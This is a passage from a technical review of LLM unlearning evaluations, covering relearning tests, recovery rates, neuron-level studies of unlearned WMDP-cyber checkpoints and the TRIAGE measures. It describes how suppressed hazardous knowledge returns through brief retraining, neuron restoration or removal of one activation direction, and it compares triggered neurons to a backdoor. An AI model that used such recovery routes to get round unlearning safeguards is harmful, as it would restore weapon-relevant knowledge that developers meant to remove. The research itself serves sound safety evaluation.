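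Rankings also changed between models. FLAT led on Llama, RMU on Mistral and LoKU on Qwen, but FLAT and LoKU each collapsed on at least one other model. Yu and colleagues ran six methods on each model three times. The choice of method explained 64% of the variation in K-Scores, and the pairing of method and model explained another 24%. Rankings on different models were still fairly similar, with correlations between 0.77 and 0.94, and most changes were near the top. A test on one model can therefore identify methods that break agents, but it is a poor guide to which of the others is best.

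In that smaller comparison, the corrected UNDIAL ranked first on Llama with a K-Score of 0.343, although the main results label it collapsed on the same model. The K-Score uses only failures on forget questions, while the label also depends on the retain questions.

The results are also weak evidence of how each method performs at its best. Most methods ran with shared settings, and the arithmetic sweep showed that a small change in learning rate can matter a lot. Most also trained on plain questions and answers, as the control adapter had, so many agents may have lost the agent format rather than the knowledge. To find out, someone would have to add examples of agent runs to each method's training and repeat the test. Yu and colleagues did not do this because they would regard the result as a different method.

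## Relearning tests and what brief retraining brings back

When an unlearned model fails every question, its answers can't show whether the knowledge is still in the weights. In a relearning test, the tester first repairs the model by training it briefly on a small amount of text, then asks the forget-set questions again.

| After brief retraining | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| Fluent writing and the forgotten answers both return | Suppression: the knowledge was still in the weights |
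| Fluent writing returns, but the forgotten answers don't | Targeted erasure |
| Neither returns | Destruction of the model |

If brief retraining brings back forgotten answers, this shows that the model had kept them only if the retraining text doesn't contain them. A few steps of training on recipes can't teach a model that Hsiao Yun-Hwa's father is a civil engineer, so a model that reliably gives such facts afterwards must have kept them. If the answers don't return, this is weaker evidence that they were erased, because longer training or different text might still bring them back.

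Rewording the questions takes less work than retraining, and Microsoft Research's *Forgotten, or just hidden?* (2026) reports that high forget scores did not guarantee that facts stayed hidden when the questions changed. But rewording can reveal hidden knowledge only if the model can still answer. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026) tested a model that GA had reduced to zero forget accuracy. They reworded the inputs, added a prompt designed to get round safeguards, showed the model five examples from the forget set, and stored its weights at lower precision. None of these methods raised accuracy above 0.03%, but relearning brought it back to 78.2%, compared with 78.9% before unlearning.

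### Four regimes of forgetting

Xu and colleagues tested six standard methods, including GA, GradDiff and KL Min. Of their two main models, Yi-6B had to unlearn computer code and research paper abstracts, and Qwen-2.5-7B had to unlearn mathematics problems. Some models received a single removal request and others up to 100 in a row. The relearning data was the same size as the forget set, and in the main tests it was the forget set itself.

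They sort the results by two differences in score. Let $E_0$ be the original model's score on some task, $E_u$ the score after unlearning and $E_r$ the score after relearning:

$$\Delta_u = E_0 - E_u, \qquad \Delta_r = E_0 - E_r$$

Forgetting is *catastrophic* if $\Delta_u$ is large on both the forget set and the retain set, and *reversible* if $\Delta_r$ on the forget set is close to zero. Combining these two distinctions gives four regimes.

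| | Reversible | Irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| **Catastrophic** | Everything collapses, and relearning restores it | Everything collapses for good |
| **Non-catastrophic** | Only the forget score falls, and relearning restores it | Only the forget knowledge goes, and it stays gone |

The bottom right cell is the goal of unlearning. The definitions set no numerical limits, so some labels are debatable. Xu and colleagues class the single-request runs as reversible and non-catastrophic, but KL Min was hardly selective in the run at the highest learning rate tested, where it lowered Yi-6B's accuracy by 12.7 points on the forget set and 12.8 on the retain set.

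### One collapse that relearning repaired and one it didn't

The next table shows KL Min, which the study calls GA+KL, on Yi-6B after 100 requests. The two runs use the same settings except for the learning rate, which is six times higher in the second. F. and R. stand for the forget and retain sets, and Ppl for perplexity. Acc is a token-level accuracy, so it probably measures how often the model predicts the next token correctly rather than how many questions it answers correctly. CSQA tests common sense, and GSM8K tests grade-school mathematics. MIA measures how well an attack picks out texts that were in the training data, with 50 equal to guessing.

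| Column | Original | $5 \times 10^{-6}$: unlearned | $5 \times 10^{-6}$: relearned | $3 \times 10^{-5}$: unlearned | $3 \times 10^{-5}$: relearned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F.Ppl | 3.8 | ∞ | 3.6 | ∞ | 5,037.1 |
| R.Ppl | 7.8 | ∞ | 8.4 | ∞ | 15,019.9 |
| F.Acc | 78.9 | 9.1 | 81.1 | 9.0 | 1.7 |
| R.Acc | 65.5 | 6.2 | 64.8 | 6.2 | 1.6 |
| CSQA | 73.1 | 19.6 | 71.6 | 19.6 | 20.6 |
| GSM8K | 39.6 | 0.0 | 40.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
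| MIA | 70.9 | 27.3 | 68.3 | 17.8 | 70.7 |

After unlearning, the two models are almost impossible to tell apart. Both have infinite perplexity, 6.2% retain accuracy and a CSQA score no better than guessing among five options. After relearning, one is close to the original model on every measure, while the other is still useless. Forget accuracy and the usual degradation scores detect the collapse in both models, but they don't show whether brief retraining can reverse it.

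When a model's perplexity is reported as infinite, the true value is finite, because softmax never gives a token a probability of exactly zero. Perplexity grows exponentially with the average loss, and in single-precision arithmetic a loss above about 89 gives a value too large to store. A model can reach that loss on some texts while much of it still works. After six requests at $3 \times 10^{-5}$, KL Min also had infinite perplexity on both sets, yet it scored 68.3 on CSQA.

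The MIA score can recover even when the model does not. In the harsher run, it returned to 70.7, almost its original value, although the model predicted fewer than 2% of the tokens correctly. Relearning had made the forget texts slightly more probable than other texts, and that small difference is enough for the attack to work.

The word "irreversible" may be too strong because the retraining itself could do harm. After six requests at $3 \times 10^{-5}$, GradDiff had left Yi-6B nearly intact, with a forget accuracy of 77.0 and a GSM8K score of 37.8. Relearning on the forget set then lowered these to 61.6 and 7.3, probably because it used the same high learning rate. Relearning at that rate could still restore some accuracy, since it raised NPO's forget accuracy from 37.8 to 57.0 after 100 requests. KL Min's collapse therefore seems to have been deeper than NPO's, but gentler retraining might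 have recovered more.

### Measuring how deep a collapse goes

Xu and colleagues compare the model's activations (its internal representations of a text), as well as its scores, before and after unlearning. Each text gives one point per layer, and many texts form a cloud.

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction in which this cloud is longest. *PCA similarity* measures how far that direction has turned, and *PCA shift* measures how far the centre of the cloud has moved along the original direction. The *mean PCA distance* is the average movement of the centre over all layers, measured in the cloud's two longest directions.

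*Centred kernel alignment* (CKA) checks whether the texts still have the same relations to one another. If the original model treats two physics abstracts as similar and a piece of code as different, CKA stays high as long as the altered model does too, even if all three points have moved. With $K_X$ and $K_Y$ as centred tables of the similarity between every pair of texts before and after the change, the formula is

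$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\mathrm{Tr}(K_X K_Y)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Tr}(K_X^2)}\,\sqrt{\mathrm{Tr}(K_Y^2)}}$$

Here $\mathrm{Tr}$ is the sum of a table's diagonal entries. The value is 1 for identical patterns and near 0 for unrelated ones.

*Fisher information* measures how much the model's predictions depend on each weight $w_i$:

$$F_i = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\partial \log p}{\partial w_i}\right)^2\right]$$

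In a deep collapse, small changes to many of the model's weights hardly affect its predictions, which may be why brief retraining achieves so little.

A shallow collapse leaves all these measures near their original values or lets relearning restore them. Suppose the only change to a model were a rise of 50 in the logit for "always" in every context. The odds of "always" would be about $5 \times 10^{21}$ times higher, so accuracy would be zero, but every layer below the output would work as before. Undoing that change would repair the model. Damage spread over many layers is harder to undo because it compounds. If each of 32 layers made its output 5% too large, the final output would be almost five times too large.

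The table gives mean PCA distances on the forget set for several models after GA.

| Model | Learning rate | Forget accuracy, unlearned | Distance, unlearned | Forget accuracy, relearned | Distance, relearned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | $3 \times 10^{-6}$ | 0.1 | 1.8 | 73.2 | 0.5 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | $6 \times 10^{-5}$ | 0.0 | 33.9 | 0.2 | 32.2 |
| Yi-6B | $6 \times 10^{-6}$ | 0.0 | 31.7 | 79.2 | 2.2 |
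| Qwen3-14B | $5 \times 10^{-6}$ | 48.4 | 40.4 | 77.0 | 10.6 |
| Qwen3-14B | $6 \times 10^{-5}$ | 2.3 | 77.5 | 4.5 | 65.2 |

On Llama, forget accuracy was nearly zero in both runs, but the distance was 19 times greater in the run that never recovered. No single threshold works for all models, because Yi-6B recovered from almost the same distance and Qwen recovered from a greater one. A tester would have to calibrate the measure on each model. These measures also describe whole layers, so they can't show whether one particular fact is still there.

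### What the retraining text contains

Retraining on the forget set is a poor test of whether knowledge survived, since a model that had lost the text could learn it again. After retraining, forget accuracy often rose above its original level, as in the table for KL Min, which shows a rise from 78.9 to 81.1. This may be because the model had extra training on the test material, which is a simpler explanation than Xu and colleagues' suggestion that unlearning followed by relearning improves the model's representations. Giving the original model the same extra training would help to decide between the two.

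They therefore also retrained the collapsed Yi-6B on other text, varying the amount as a share of the forget set's size.

| Amount of retraining text | Forget set | Retain set | Unrelated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 10% | 67.3 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| 30% | 75.8 | 11.2 | 6.5 |
| 60% | 77.1 | 45.2 | 38.8 |
| 100% | 79.2 | 75.9 | 65.7 |

These figures are accuracies on the forget texts, where the original model scored 78.9%. Retraining on the retain set restored nearly all of that accuracy, and retraining on unrelated text restored most of it, although neither contained the forget texts. This shows that the model was not destroyed, but it is weaker evidence that the forgotten content survived. A model that has never seen an abstract can still predict many of its words from grammar and knowledge of the subject. The study has no reference model retrained without the forget texts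 to show how high such a model would score, so the recovery to 65.7% might mainly reflect a regained ability to predict ordinary English and code.

The choice of retraining text matters even more when the model still writes normally. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) studied methods that, like RMU, disrupt a model's internal representations of the forget text. The forget sets came from WMDP, a collection of multiple-choice questions on knowledge that could help someone build weapons or carry out cyberattacks. Retraining on a few examples from the forget set, or on related ones, fully restored the knowledge, and training on biology also restored cybersecurity answers. Training on irrelevant text restored nothing. *BLUR* (2025) also found that relearning worked better the more its data overlapped with the unlearned data. Unrelated text can therefore repair a general collapse, but it may not bring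 back knowledge that a more selective method has hidden.

In their study, Xu and colleagues came closest to permanent, selective forgetting by combining GradDiff with WAGLE, which changes mainly the weights that matter most for the forget set. On Qwen3-8B, forget accuracy fell from 78.3 to 48.5, and retraining on unrelated text raised it only to 53.2. Retain accuracy fell from 63.0 to 56.5. Retraining on related text might have recovered more.

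### Retraining on some facts and testing others

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, retrained a model on closely related material without giving away the answers. They split the forget set into two groups of independent facts, $T$ and $V$, and had the model unlearn both. They then retrained it on $T$ and tested it only on $V$.

The data include the facts that Juan Carlos I became King of Spain in 1975 and that Pac-Man came out in 1980. Knowing the first doesn't help anyone guess the second. If training on the first brings back the second, the model must have kept it, and the training has undone a general tendency to avoid such answers. Retraining on some forgotten facts and testing on others also allows far more retraining than using the same facts for both, where every extra example risks teaching the model the answers being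 tested.

The experiments used Llama 3 8B and four datasets: dates of events, MMLU questions, a version of WMDP without near-duplicates, and random birthdays of invented people. $T$ had 628 facts and $V$ had 157. Unlearning used plain sentences, while retraining and testing used multiple-choice questions. The main results cover only models that had lost no more than 5% of their retain accuracy, which excludes collapsed models. To recover as much as possible, the tester tried six learning rates and kept the best result from six epochs.

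The main measure compares the unlearned model with the original after both have had the same retraining:

$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the unlearned model after retraining on } T}{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the original model after retraining on } T}$$

For facts the model had learned in its original training, the rate was at least 88% for all three methods tested (GradDiff, RMU and training on wrong answers). If the original model scores 70%, a rate of 88% means a score of about 62%. Guessing would score 25%, a rate of 36%, but even allowing for that, most of the knowledge had survived. Retraining often recovered the answers even from plain GA models with no retain term, so stronger unlearning didn't reliably remove the knowledge.

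The invented birthdays gave the opposite result for GradDiff, with a recovery rate below 35%. This is close to what guessing would produce if the original model knew nearly all the birthdays. RMU's rate was still high. The model had learned the birthdays in a short extra training phase, as models learn TOFU's fictional authors, so GradDiff may erase recently added facts much better than facts from the original training. Deeb and Roger warn that tests on added facts can overstate how well a method works, and this applies to most of the evidence from TOFU.

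A flaw in the data can also change the result of a relearning test. In an early version of the birthday dataset, some names appeared more than once with different birthdays, and retraining seemed to recover the forgotten information. After Deeb and Roger removed the duplicates, retraining after GradDiff no longer recovered most of it.

A low recovery rate doesn't prove erasure. If each fact is hidden in a different part of the model's weights, retraining on $T$ might recover those facts but leave $V$ hidden. To test this, Deeb and Roger built a model that certainly still held the facts. They stored the birthdays in the first half of its layers, froze those layers, and ran GradDiff on the second half only. The retain set contained other people's birthdays, so the model had to suppress some birthdays and still output others. Forget accuracy fell to 35%, and retraining on $T$ raised accuracy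 on $V$ to 83%. The relearning test therefore detected hidden facts in one difficult but artificial case.

### Methods that resist relearning

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, used the same kind of split and found methods that resist relearning much better. The table shows their results for WMDP's cybersecurity questions on Llama-3.1-8B. MLP Breaking disrupts the outputs of the feed-forward layers, and CIR and MCU are additions that limit unlearning to certain directions of the model's activity.

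| Method | MMLU | Forget accuracy | After retraining on $T$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 65.1 | 57.6 | – |
| RMU | 52.8 | 28.7 | 54.6 |
| MLP Breaking | 61.8 | 27.3 | 55.8 |
| MLP Breaking with CIR | 65.0 | 20.2 | 37.2 |
| MLP Breaking with CIR and MCU | 64.7 | 25.9 | 31.6 |

After retraining, RMU's model regained nearly all its accuracy, in line with the 2024 result. The best new combination reached only 31.6%, 6.6 points above guessing, and barely lowered the MMLU score. The original model was not retrained here, so these figures aren't recovery rates in the earlier sense. Most of the improvement comes from CIR, since MCU without CIR lowered the final score only from 55.8 to 52.0.

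Xiao and colleagues explain the difference through principal components, the directions that PCA finds. They observed that GA mostly changes the model along the few directions in which its activations vary most, and that relearning often undid more than 90% of the change there. In a simplified linear analysis, the share that relearning undoes after $t$ steps is about

$$1 - e^{-c\,\sigma^2 t}$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance along the direction and $c$ is a constant. If relearning undoes 90% of the change in one direction, it undoes only about 2% in a direction with a hundredth of the variance. CIR and MCU steer unlearning towards these low-variance directions.

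*Unlearning That Lasts* reports that JensUn also resisted relearning: an attacker who retrained the model on part of the forget set recovered little or none of the rest. The 88% figure therefore applies to the methods tested in 2024, including GradDiff, and is not a limit on what unlearning can achieve.

### When the test supplies the answers

A relearning test can also fail by teaching the model something new. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, showed this with Phi-1.5, which came out before TOFU and so can't have been trained on its fictitious authors. They trained it on 100, 200 or 500 multiple-choice questions about those authors, and its accuracy on other questions about them rose significantly. In an unlearned model, the same rise would look like returning knowledge.

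Feng and colleagues attribute the rise to accidental patterns that TOFU's questions share. Their set has ten questions for each author, so if they split it by question, some of the gain could also come from training and testing on the same people. Either way, the gain reflects the retraining data, not knowledge that survived unlearning.

The direct control is to give the same retraining to a model that never knew the facts. Deeb and Roger did this with the birthdays. Their best score on $V$ was 31.2%, and picking the best of many scores could alone lift a result a few points above 25%. A rise to 83% therefore can't be new learning. For facts from the original training, such as historical dates, there is no comparable model that never saw them. The results of Xiao and colleagues provide limited evidence here. Training on $T$ left their most resistant model at 31.6% on $V$, so the cybersecurity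 facts in $T$ probably reveal little about those in $V$.

Another safeguard is to keep the retraining small. Feng and colleagues want testers to state an "injection budget", a limit on how much information the test may add. They describe an earlier experiment in which RMU lowered a model's accuracy on WMDP's biology questions from 64.4% to 29.9%, and retraining on just five retain-set examples raised it to 62.4%, or roughly 400 more correct answers. Five examples can't contain 400 facts, so nearly all of that knowledge must already have been in the model, unless the examples taught it some trick for spotting the right option.

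Measured recovery also depends on how answers are scored. When Feng and colleagues scored retrained models by the letter they chose, accuracy returned to about its original level. It did not when they compared the probabilities of the full answer texts, especially after NPO. The 88% result comes from multiple-choice questions, so it shows that the models could recognise the right answers again. It would take a separate test to show whether they could also write those answers unprompted.

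## Weight changes and neurons inside unlearned models

A relearning test retrains the model before measuring it, so a tester must always work out whether the retraining uncovered old knowledge or added new knowledge. Two studies from autumn 2026 mostly avoid this problem by comparing a model's internals before and after unlearning. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, published on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog, looked at individual neurons. Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, measured which kinds of text a model had changed on.

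### Picking a letter and ranking the answers

Shone and Dunlap studied 23 public model checkpoints (saved versions) that other developers had put through unlearning meant to remove cybersecurity knowledge. They tested the checkpoints on the 1,987 multiple-choice questions of WMDP-cyber, the cybersecurity part of WMDP. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) argues that an unlearned model is safer because it lacks the hazardous knowledge even if someone gets past its safeguards, but this holds only if unlearning has removed the knowledge.

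The usual way to score such a test is to see which letter the model picks. The other way is to compare the probabilities the model gives to the text of each answer. Suppose the question is which port SSH normally uses, and the right option is B, "port 22". After unlearning, the model gives the letters A to D probabilities of 0.24, 0.23, 0.28 and 0.25, so it picks C, which is wrong. But it gives the text "port 22" a probability of 0.0004 and each of the other three answers 0.0001 or less. It still ranks the right answer first, although it would hardly ever write it.

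Infobae's *Anthropic halló que 14 de 23 modelos de IA conservan conocimiento* (2026) reports that when the unlearned models were scored on the answer letter they chose, their accuracy had fallen towards the 25% expected from guessing, while their general performance held up. When they were scored on the text of the answers instead, 14 of the 23 still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions that the original model had got right. It makes sense to leave out the questions the original got wrong, because unlearning could not have removed that knowledge.

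The 25% baseline is probably too low here, even though a majority is well above it, because the right answer may sound more plausible than the others or follow from harmless knowledge of computing. Training a model from scratch without any text about hacking would show how many answers can be ranked correctly in these ways.

In Feng and colleagues' relearning tests, the two scores disagreed in the other direction, since only accuracy by letter fully recovered. So neither score is reliably more sensitive, and a low result on one is weak evidence of erasure if the other is high. Ranking a correct answer first also takes much less knowledge than explaining it. As Infobae points out, the study did not measure whether any of these models could help someone carry out an attack.

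### Neurons that react to cybersecurity text

To find out how the scores had fallen, Shone and Dunlap compared each feed-forward neuron with the same neuron in the original model. Each of these neurons multiplies a fixed vector by its activation and adds the result to the *residual stream*, a running total that each layer passes to the next. The model computes its logits from the final total. If a neuron's activation rises from 0.4 to 20, it adds 50 times as much, which can outweigh what the other neurons contribute towards the right answer.

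In the checkpoints that did best on the standard test, Shone and Dunlap found neurons that fired 20 to 100 times more strongly on cybersecurity text after unlearning but stayed weak on other text, Infobae reports. The extra activity disrupted the calculation of the answer without removing the knowledge behind it. They compare this to a *backdoor*, a hidden rule that changes a model's behaviour only when the input contains a particular trigger, which here is the subject of the question.

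The best-scoring methods may end up this way because WMDP's methods train on one collection of text, while the test may include questions that the collection doesn't cover. A method that deleted exactly the facts in the collection would leave many test answers untouched and score poorly. Getting the model's accuracy down to 25% requires something that affects the whole subject, and reacting to anything that looks like cybersecurity is an easy way to do that. According to Infobae, Shone and Dunlap themselves think a technique that truly erased the dangerous information might not do well on current tests.

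### Answers suppressed near the output

Gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO and TAR (a method designed to withstand later retraining) produced a different pattern. The model seemed to compute the answer in its middle layers and then suppress it near the output. The changes also affected text unrelated to cybersecurity. 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026) adds that neurons already active on every kind of text became 3 to 50 times more active, and hundreds of times more active with TAR.

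Late suppression is roughly what one would expect from these objectives, because the forget loss depends only on the output probability and does not reward the model for losing the fact in an earlier layer.

The pattern may also be a mild form of collapse. A neuron that is active on all text adds its vector in every context, so making it much stronger changes every next-word prediction, even in text about cookery or history. The model might still work after a moderate increase, as these checkpoints reportedly did, but a larger one could make the same few tokens dominate everywhere and produce output like "always always always". If most of the damage is near the output and the earlier layers still work, that would also help to explain why brief retraining can repair some collapsed models. This is a guess about how the two findings fit together, and checking it would require following the same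 neurons through a run that ends in collapse.

Neither Infobae nor 凤凰网 lists GradDiff or KL minimisation among the methods. Both methods include the ascent term, so late suppression seems likely in them too, though their retain terms might limit its effect on unrelated text.

### Undoing the changes

In some of the models, Shone and Dunlap restored a small group of altered neurons to their state before unlearning, and lost answers came back. Restoring neurons chosen at random had almost no effect.

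If restoring the original neurons put the knowledge back, the experiment wouldn't show that the knowledge had survived. The random control doesn't rule this out, since random neurons might not have held the facts in the first place. Stronger evidence against it is how widely a model spreads each fact. In a companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get one fact wrong usually takes changes to many neurons. 凤凰网 (ifeng.com) gives a range of 44 to 273 neurons for 15 of the 18 facts they tested. A small group of neurons is therefore unlikely to hold the answers to many separate questions, although it could easily block them.

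Unlearning with two methods, K-FADE and CUT, had shifted the model's internal state on cybersecurity questions in one common direction. In another experiment, Shone and Dunlap removed only that shift, without restoring any neurons. The share of questions on which the right answer ranked first rose from under half to a large majority, 凤凰网 reports. One direction can't encode hundreds of different answers, so the answers must have been elsewhere in the model. These models seem to have failed the answer-text test before the shift was removed, so the nine checkpoints outside the 14 in the main result may not have lost their knowledge either.

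The companion post has an example of what real removal might look like. After changes to the neurons that help it recall that Gabriel García Márquez wrote *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, the model named Jorge Luis Borges, another famous Latin American writer. A retrained reference model makes the same kind of fluent wrong guess about TOFU's authors. Removing one fact without damaging others is hard, though. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds the word "John" on questions about both John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and the author of the fourth Gospel. Switching it off to remove knowledge of the hacking tool could also damage the answer about the Gospel.

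Shone and Dunlap suspect that a finished model may be unable to forget cybersecurity knowledge completely when that knowledge isn't in the list of data to remove. They suggest instead keeping dangerous information separate as soon as training starts. Inc. Russia notes that the results cover particular models and methods and don't prove that complete removal is impossible.

### Measuring change on three kinds of text

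Ataee and Triantafillou study how far the effects of unlearning spread, rather than whether a fact survives. Their framework, TRIAGE, compares a model before and after unlearning on three collections of text: the forget text $C_F$; related text $C_A$, from the same field, which the model should keep; and general text $C_G$, from Wikipedia articles. Many earlier tests compare only the forget text with general text, so they can't show whether a model that unlearned bioweapons also lost ordinary biology.

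The main measure, Concept Fisher or CoFi, applies Fisher information to one collection of text at a time. For each weight $w_i$, it averages the squared derivative of the loss $\mathcal{L}$ over the texts in a collection $C$. Putting these averages in one long list gives a vector $F(C)$ for the original model and $F'(C)$ for the unlearned one. The CoFi shift is the length of the difference between them, relative to the original:

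$$\Delta\mathrm{CoFi}(C) = \frac{\|F(C) - F'(C)\|}{\|F(C)\|} \times 100\%$$

If a model had only two weights, with values of 3 and 4 before unlearning and 3 and 1 after, the difference would have length 3 and the original vector length 5, so the shift would be 60%. CoFi doesn't record which weights moved. All three shifts cover the same set of weights, but they differ in the text on which the model's sensitivity to those weights has changed.

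Concept Hessian, or CHess, does the same with curvature, the second derivative of the loss for each weight. Curvature is high where a small change to the weight makes the loss rise steeply and low where the loss is flat. Calculating it exactly would take far too much computation, so Ataee and Triantafillou estimate it. They move every weight up or down by a tiny amount $\epsilon$, with a random sign $z_i$ for each, and see how the gradient changes:

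$$H_i(C) \approx \mathbb{E}_z\!\left[z_i\,\frac{\nabla_i \mathcal{L}(w+\epsilon z) - \nabla_i \mathcal{L}(w-\epsilon z)}{2\epsilon}\right]$$

The effects of the other weights have random signs and cancel on average, which leaves only the curvature for $w_i$. But with only about four random draws per batch, they don't cancel completely. Three methods that hardly changed the model still show CHess shifts of 22% to 29%, so values in that range are probably noise. The classification does not use CHess.

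### Four classes and a gap in the data

TRIAGE classifies each checkpoint by the size of its CoFi shifts and by the *globality ratio*, which compares the shift on general text with the larger of the other two:

$$\rho = \frac{\Delta\mathrm{CoFi}(C_G)}{\max\big(\Delta\mathrm{CoFi}(C_F),\,\Delta\mathrm{CoFi}(C_A)\big)}$$

A checkpoint goes into the first class in this table whose rule it meets.

| Class | Rule |
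|---|---|
| No-op | All three shifts are below 1.5% |
| Globally destructive | $\rho$ is at least 0.75 and the shift on general text is above 1% |
| Partially localised | The shift on forget text is larger than on related text |
| Collateral dominant | The shift on related text is at least as large as on forget text |

The threshold of 0.75 comes from the results. Among 65 method-model pairs on WMDP that showed a real change, no ratio fell between 0.66 and 0.85, so any threshold in that interval would classify these checkpoints the same way.

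The gap is weaker evidence than it would be if all 65 results were independent. Twelve methods on four models make only 48 pairs, so the 65 must include some of the eight variants that Ataee and Triantafillou also ran, which behaved much like the methods they came from. Ataee and Triantafillou describe the threshold as a feature of this data, not a universal constant. A new model or benchmark could well produce ratios inside the gap.

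### Where GradDiff and its relatives fall

The next table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B on WMDP, averaged over biology and cybersecurity. The perplexity columns show how many times higher perplexity was after unlearning. The ratios in the fifth column are calculated from the published shifts.

| Method | CoFi: forget | CoFi: related | CoFi: general | $\rho$ | Perplexity: related | Perplexity: general | Class |
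|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATU | 0.03% | 0.03% | 0.21% | – | 1.0 | 1.0 | No-op |
| RMU | 7.05% | 6.04% | 0.24% | 0.03 | $10^{2}$ | 1.0 | Partially localised |
| NPO | 6.06% | 12.24% | 1.85% | 0.15 | $10^{30}$ | 1.1 | Collateral dominant |
| SimNPO | 6.56% | 11.62% | 2.20% | 0.19 | $10^{29}$ | 1.1 | Collateral dominant |
| DPO | 7.60% | 17.82% | 0.22% | 0.01 | $10^{28}$ | 1.0 | Collateral dominant |
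| LoKU | 14.21% | 14.41% | 12.20% | 0.85 | $10^{4}$ | $10^{3}$ | Globally destructive |
| GA | 4.17% | 6.86% | 15.26% | 2.2 | $10^{70}$ | $10^{3}$ | Globally destructive |
| GradDiff | 2.81% | 4.69% | 11.40% | 2.4 | $10^{70}$ | $10^{2}$ | Globally destructive |

GA and GradDiff changed the model more on Wikipedia text than on the material it was supposed to forget, and GradDiff's retain term made little difference to this. Both methods reduced forget accuracy to the level of guessing and raised perplexity on the forget text by a factor of about $10^{72}$, a rise in average loss of about 166 per token. Ataee and Triantafillou did not test KL minimisation.

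The CoFi figure for GA is very uncertain because the 95% interval for its shift on general text, 15.26% plus or minus 16.1 points, includes zero. The thousandfold rise in perplexity on general text is firmer evidence that the model collapsed.

NPO and SimNPO had almost no effect on general text and affected related text more than the forget text. This only partly agrees with Shone and Dunlap's finding that both methods also affect unrelated text. But the two studies used different checkpoints, and a neuron can become more active on all text without making ordinary predictions much worse.

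The perplexity column also shows damage that multiple-choice tests almost miss. DPO, which trains the model to prefer other answers to the forget answers, raised perplexity on related text by a factor of $10^{28}$, so the model could hardly predict ordinary text about biology or computer security. Yet its accuracy on MMLU questions about those subjects fell by only 6.6% of its original value. It also handled Wikipedia text normally, so a check on general text would not reveal the damage.

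### A local change can still hide the knowledge

RMU is the only method in the table whose largest effect was on the forget text, so on CoFi it looks closest to targeted erasure. The margin is small, at 7.05% against 6.04%, and accuracy on related MMLU questions fell by 28%. A mechanism that reacts to a whole subject, as Shone and Dunlap's triggered neurons do, would likely cause this kind of damage on harmless related questions.

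RMU also failed to remove the knowledge. Ataee and Triantafillou gave 11 of the 12 checkpoints the same short retraining, and RMU's forget accuracy rose by 27 percentage points. Only a variant of RMU gained more. A change confined to the right text therefore doesn't prove that the facts are gone. Ataee and Triantafillou note that a CoFi shift could come from removal, suppression or the model reaching the same fact by another route.

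GradDiff, GA and LoKU gained at most 1.2 points from the retraining, but their large shifts on general text suggest that the models had collapsed. The small gains alone would make these methods look like the most thorough at erasing knowledge, so TRIAGE is useful for telling collapse from erasure. The methods in the no-op class also gained almost nothing, because they had hardly forgotten anything. Xu and colleagues restored some collapsed models that had gone through gentler unlearning, so collapse isn't always permanent.

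Simpler checks would have detected collapse nearly as well as CoFi, since general accuracy and perplexity on general text both pick out the same broken checkpoints. CoFi adds more when a model's outputs make the unlearning look selective. After NPO, accuracy fell by 29% on forget questions and 16% on related ones, which suggests that the forgetting was at least partly targeted, but the CoFi shift was twice as large on related text as on forget text. It isn't clear which measure is right. Across all 12 methods, the CoFi gap between forget and related text had almost no correlation with the accuracy gap ($r = -0.13$). CoFi may be detecting harm that multiple-choice questions miss, as the perplexity figures suggest for NPO and DPO, or changes that have little practical effect. Ataee and Triantafillou don't claim that CoFi predicts damage, and recommend using it to choose which checkpoints need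 more testing.

### Different results on other data

Both studies get their main evidence from WMDP's multiple-choice questions. Shone and Dunlap used the cybersecurity part, and TRIAGE's threshold and relearning results also come from WMDP. CoFi depends on the texts used to measure it, so it could miss knowledge that appears only under a different style of prompt.

TRIAGE also covers TOFU and MUSE, where the same methods often fall into different classes. On MUSE's books, NPO shifted Llama-3.1-8B by 13.29% on the forget text and only 0.03% on related text, a far more local change than on WMDP. This difference makes sense because the books form one self-contained fictional world, while hazardous biology overlaps with the rest of biology. The class also depends on the model. On WMDP, RMU was partially localised on the Llama models, collateral dominant on Zephyr-7B and a no-op on Qwen3-32B.

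On TOFU, most runs with Llama and Zephyr produced CoFi shifts close to zero. Ataee and Triantafillou point out that such small shifts could be correct, because the models learned the invented biographies in a short extra training phase, and undoing it may not require much change. But perplexity hardly moved in these runs either, and if that includes perplexity on the forget text, a simpler explanation is that the models forgot very little. In the Llama-2 results on TOFU, matching the retrained reference would have raised perplexity on the forget answers at least sixfold.
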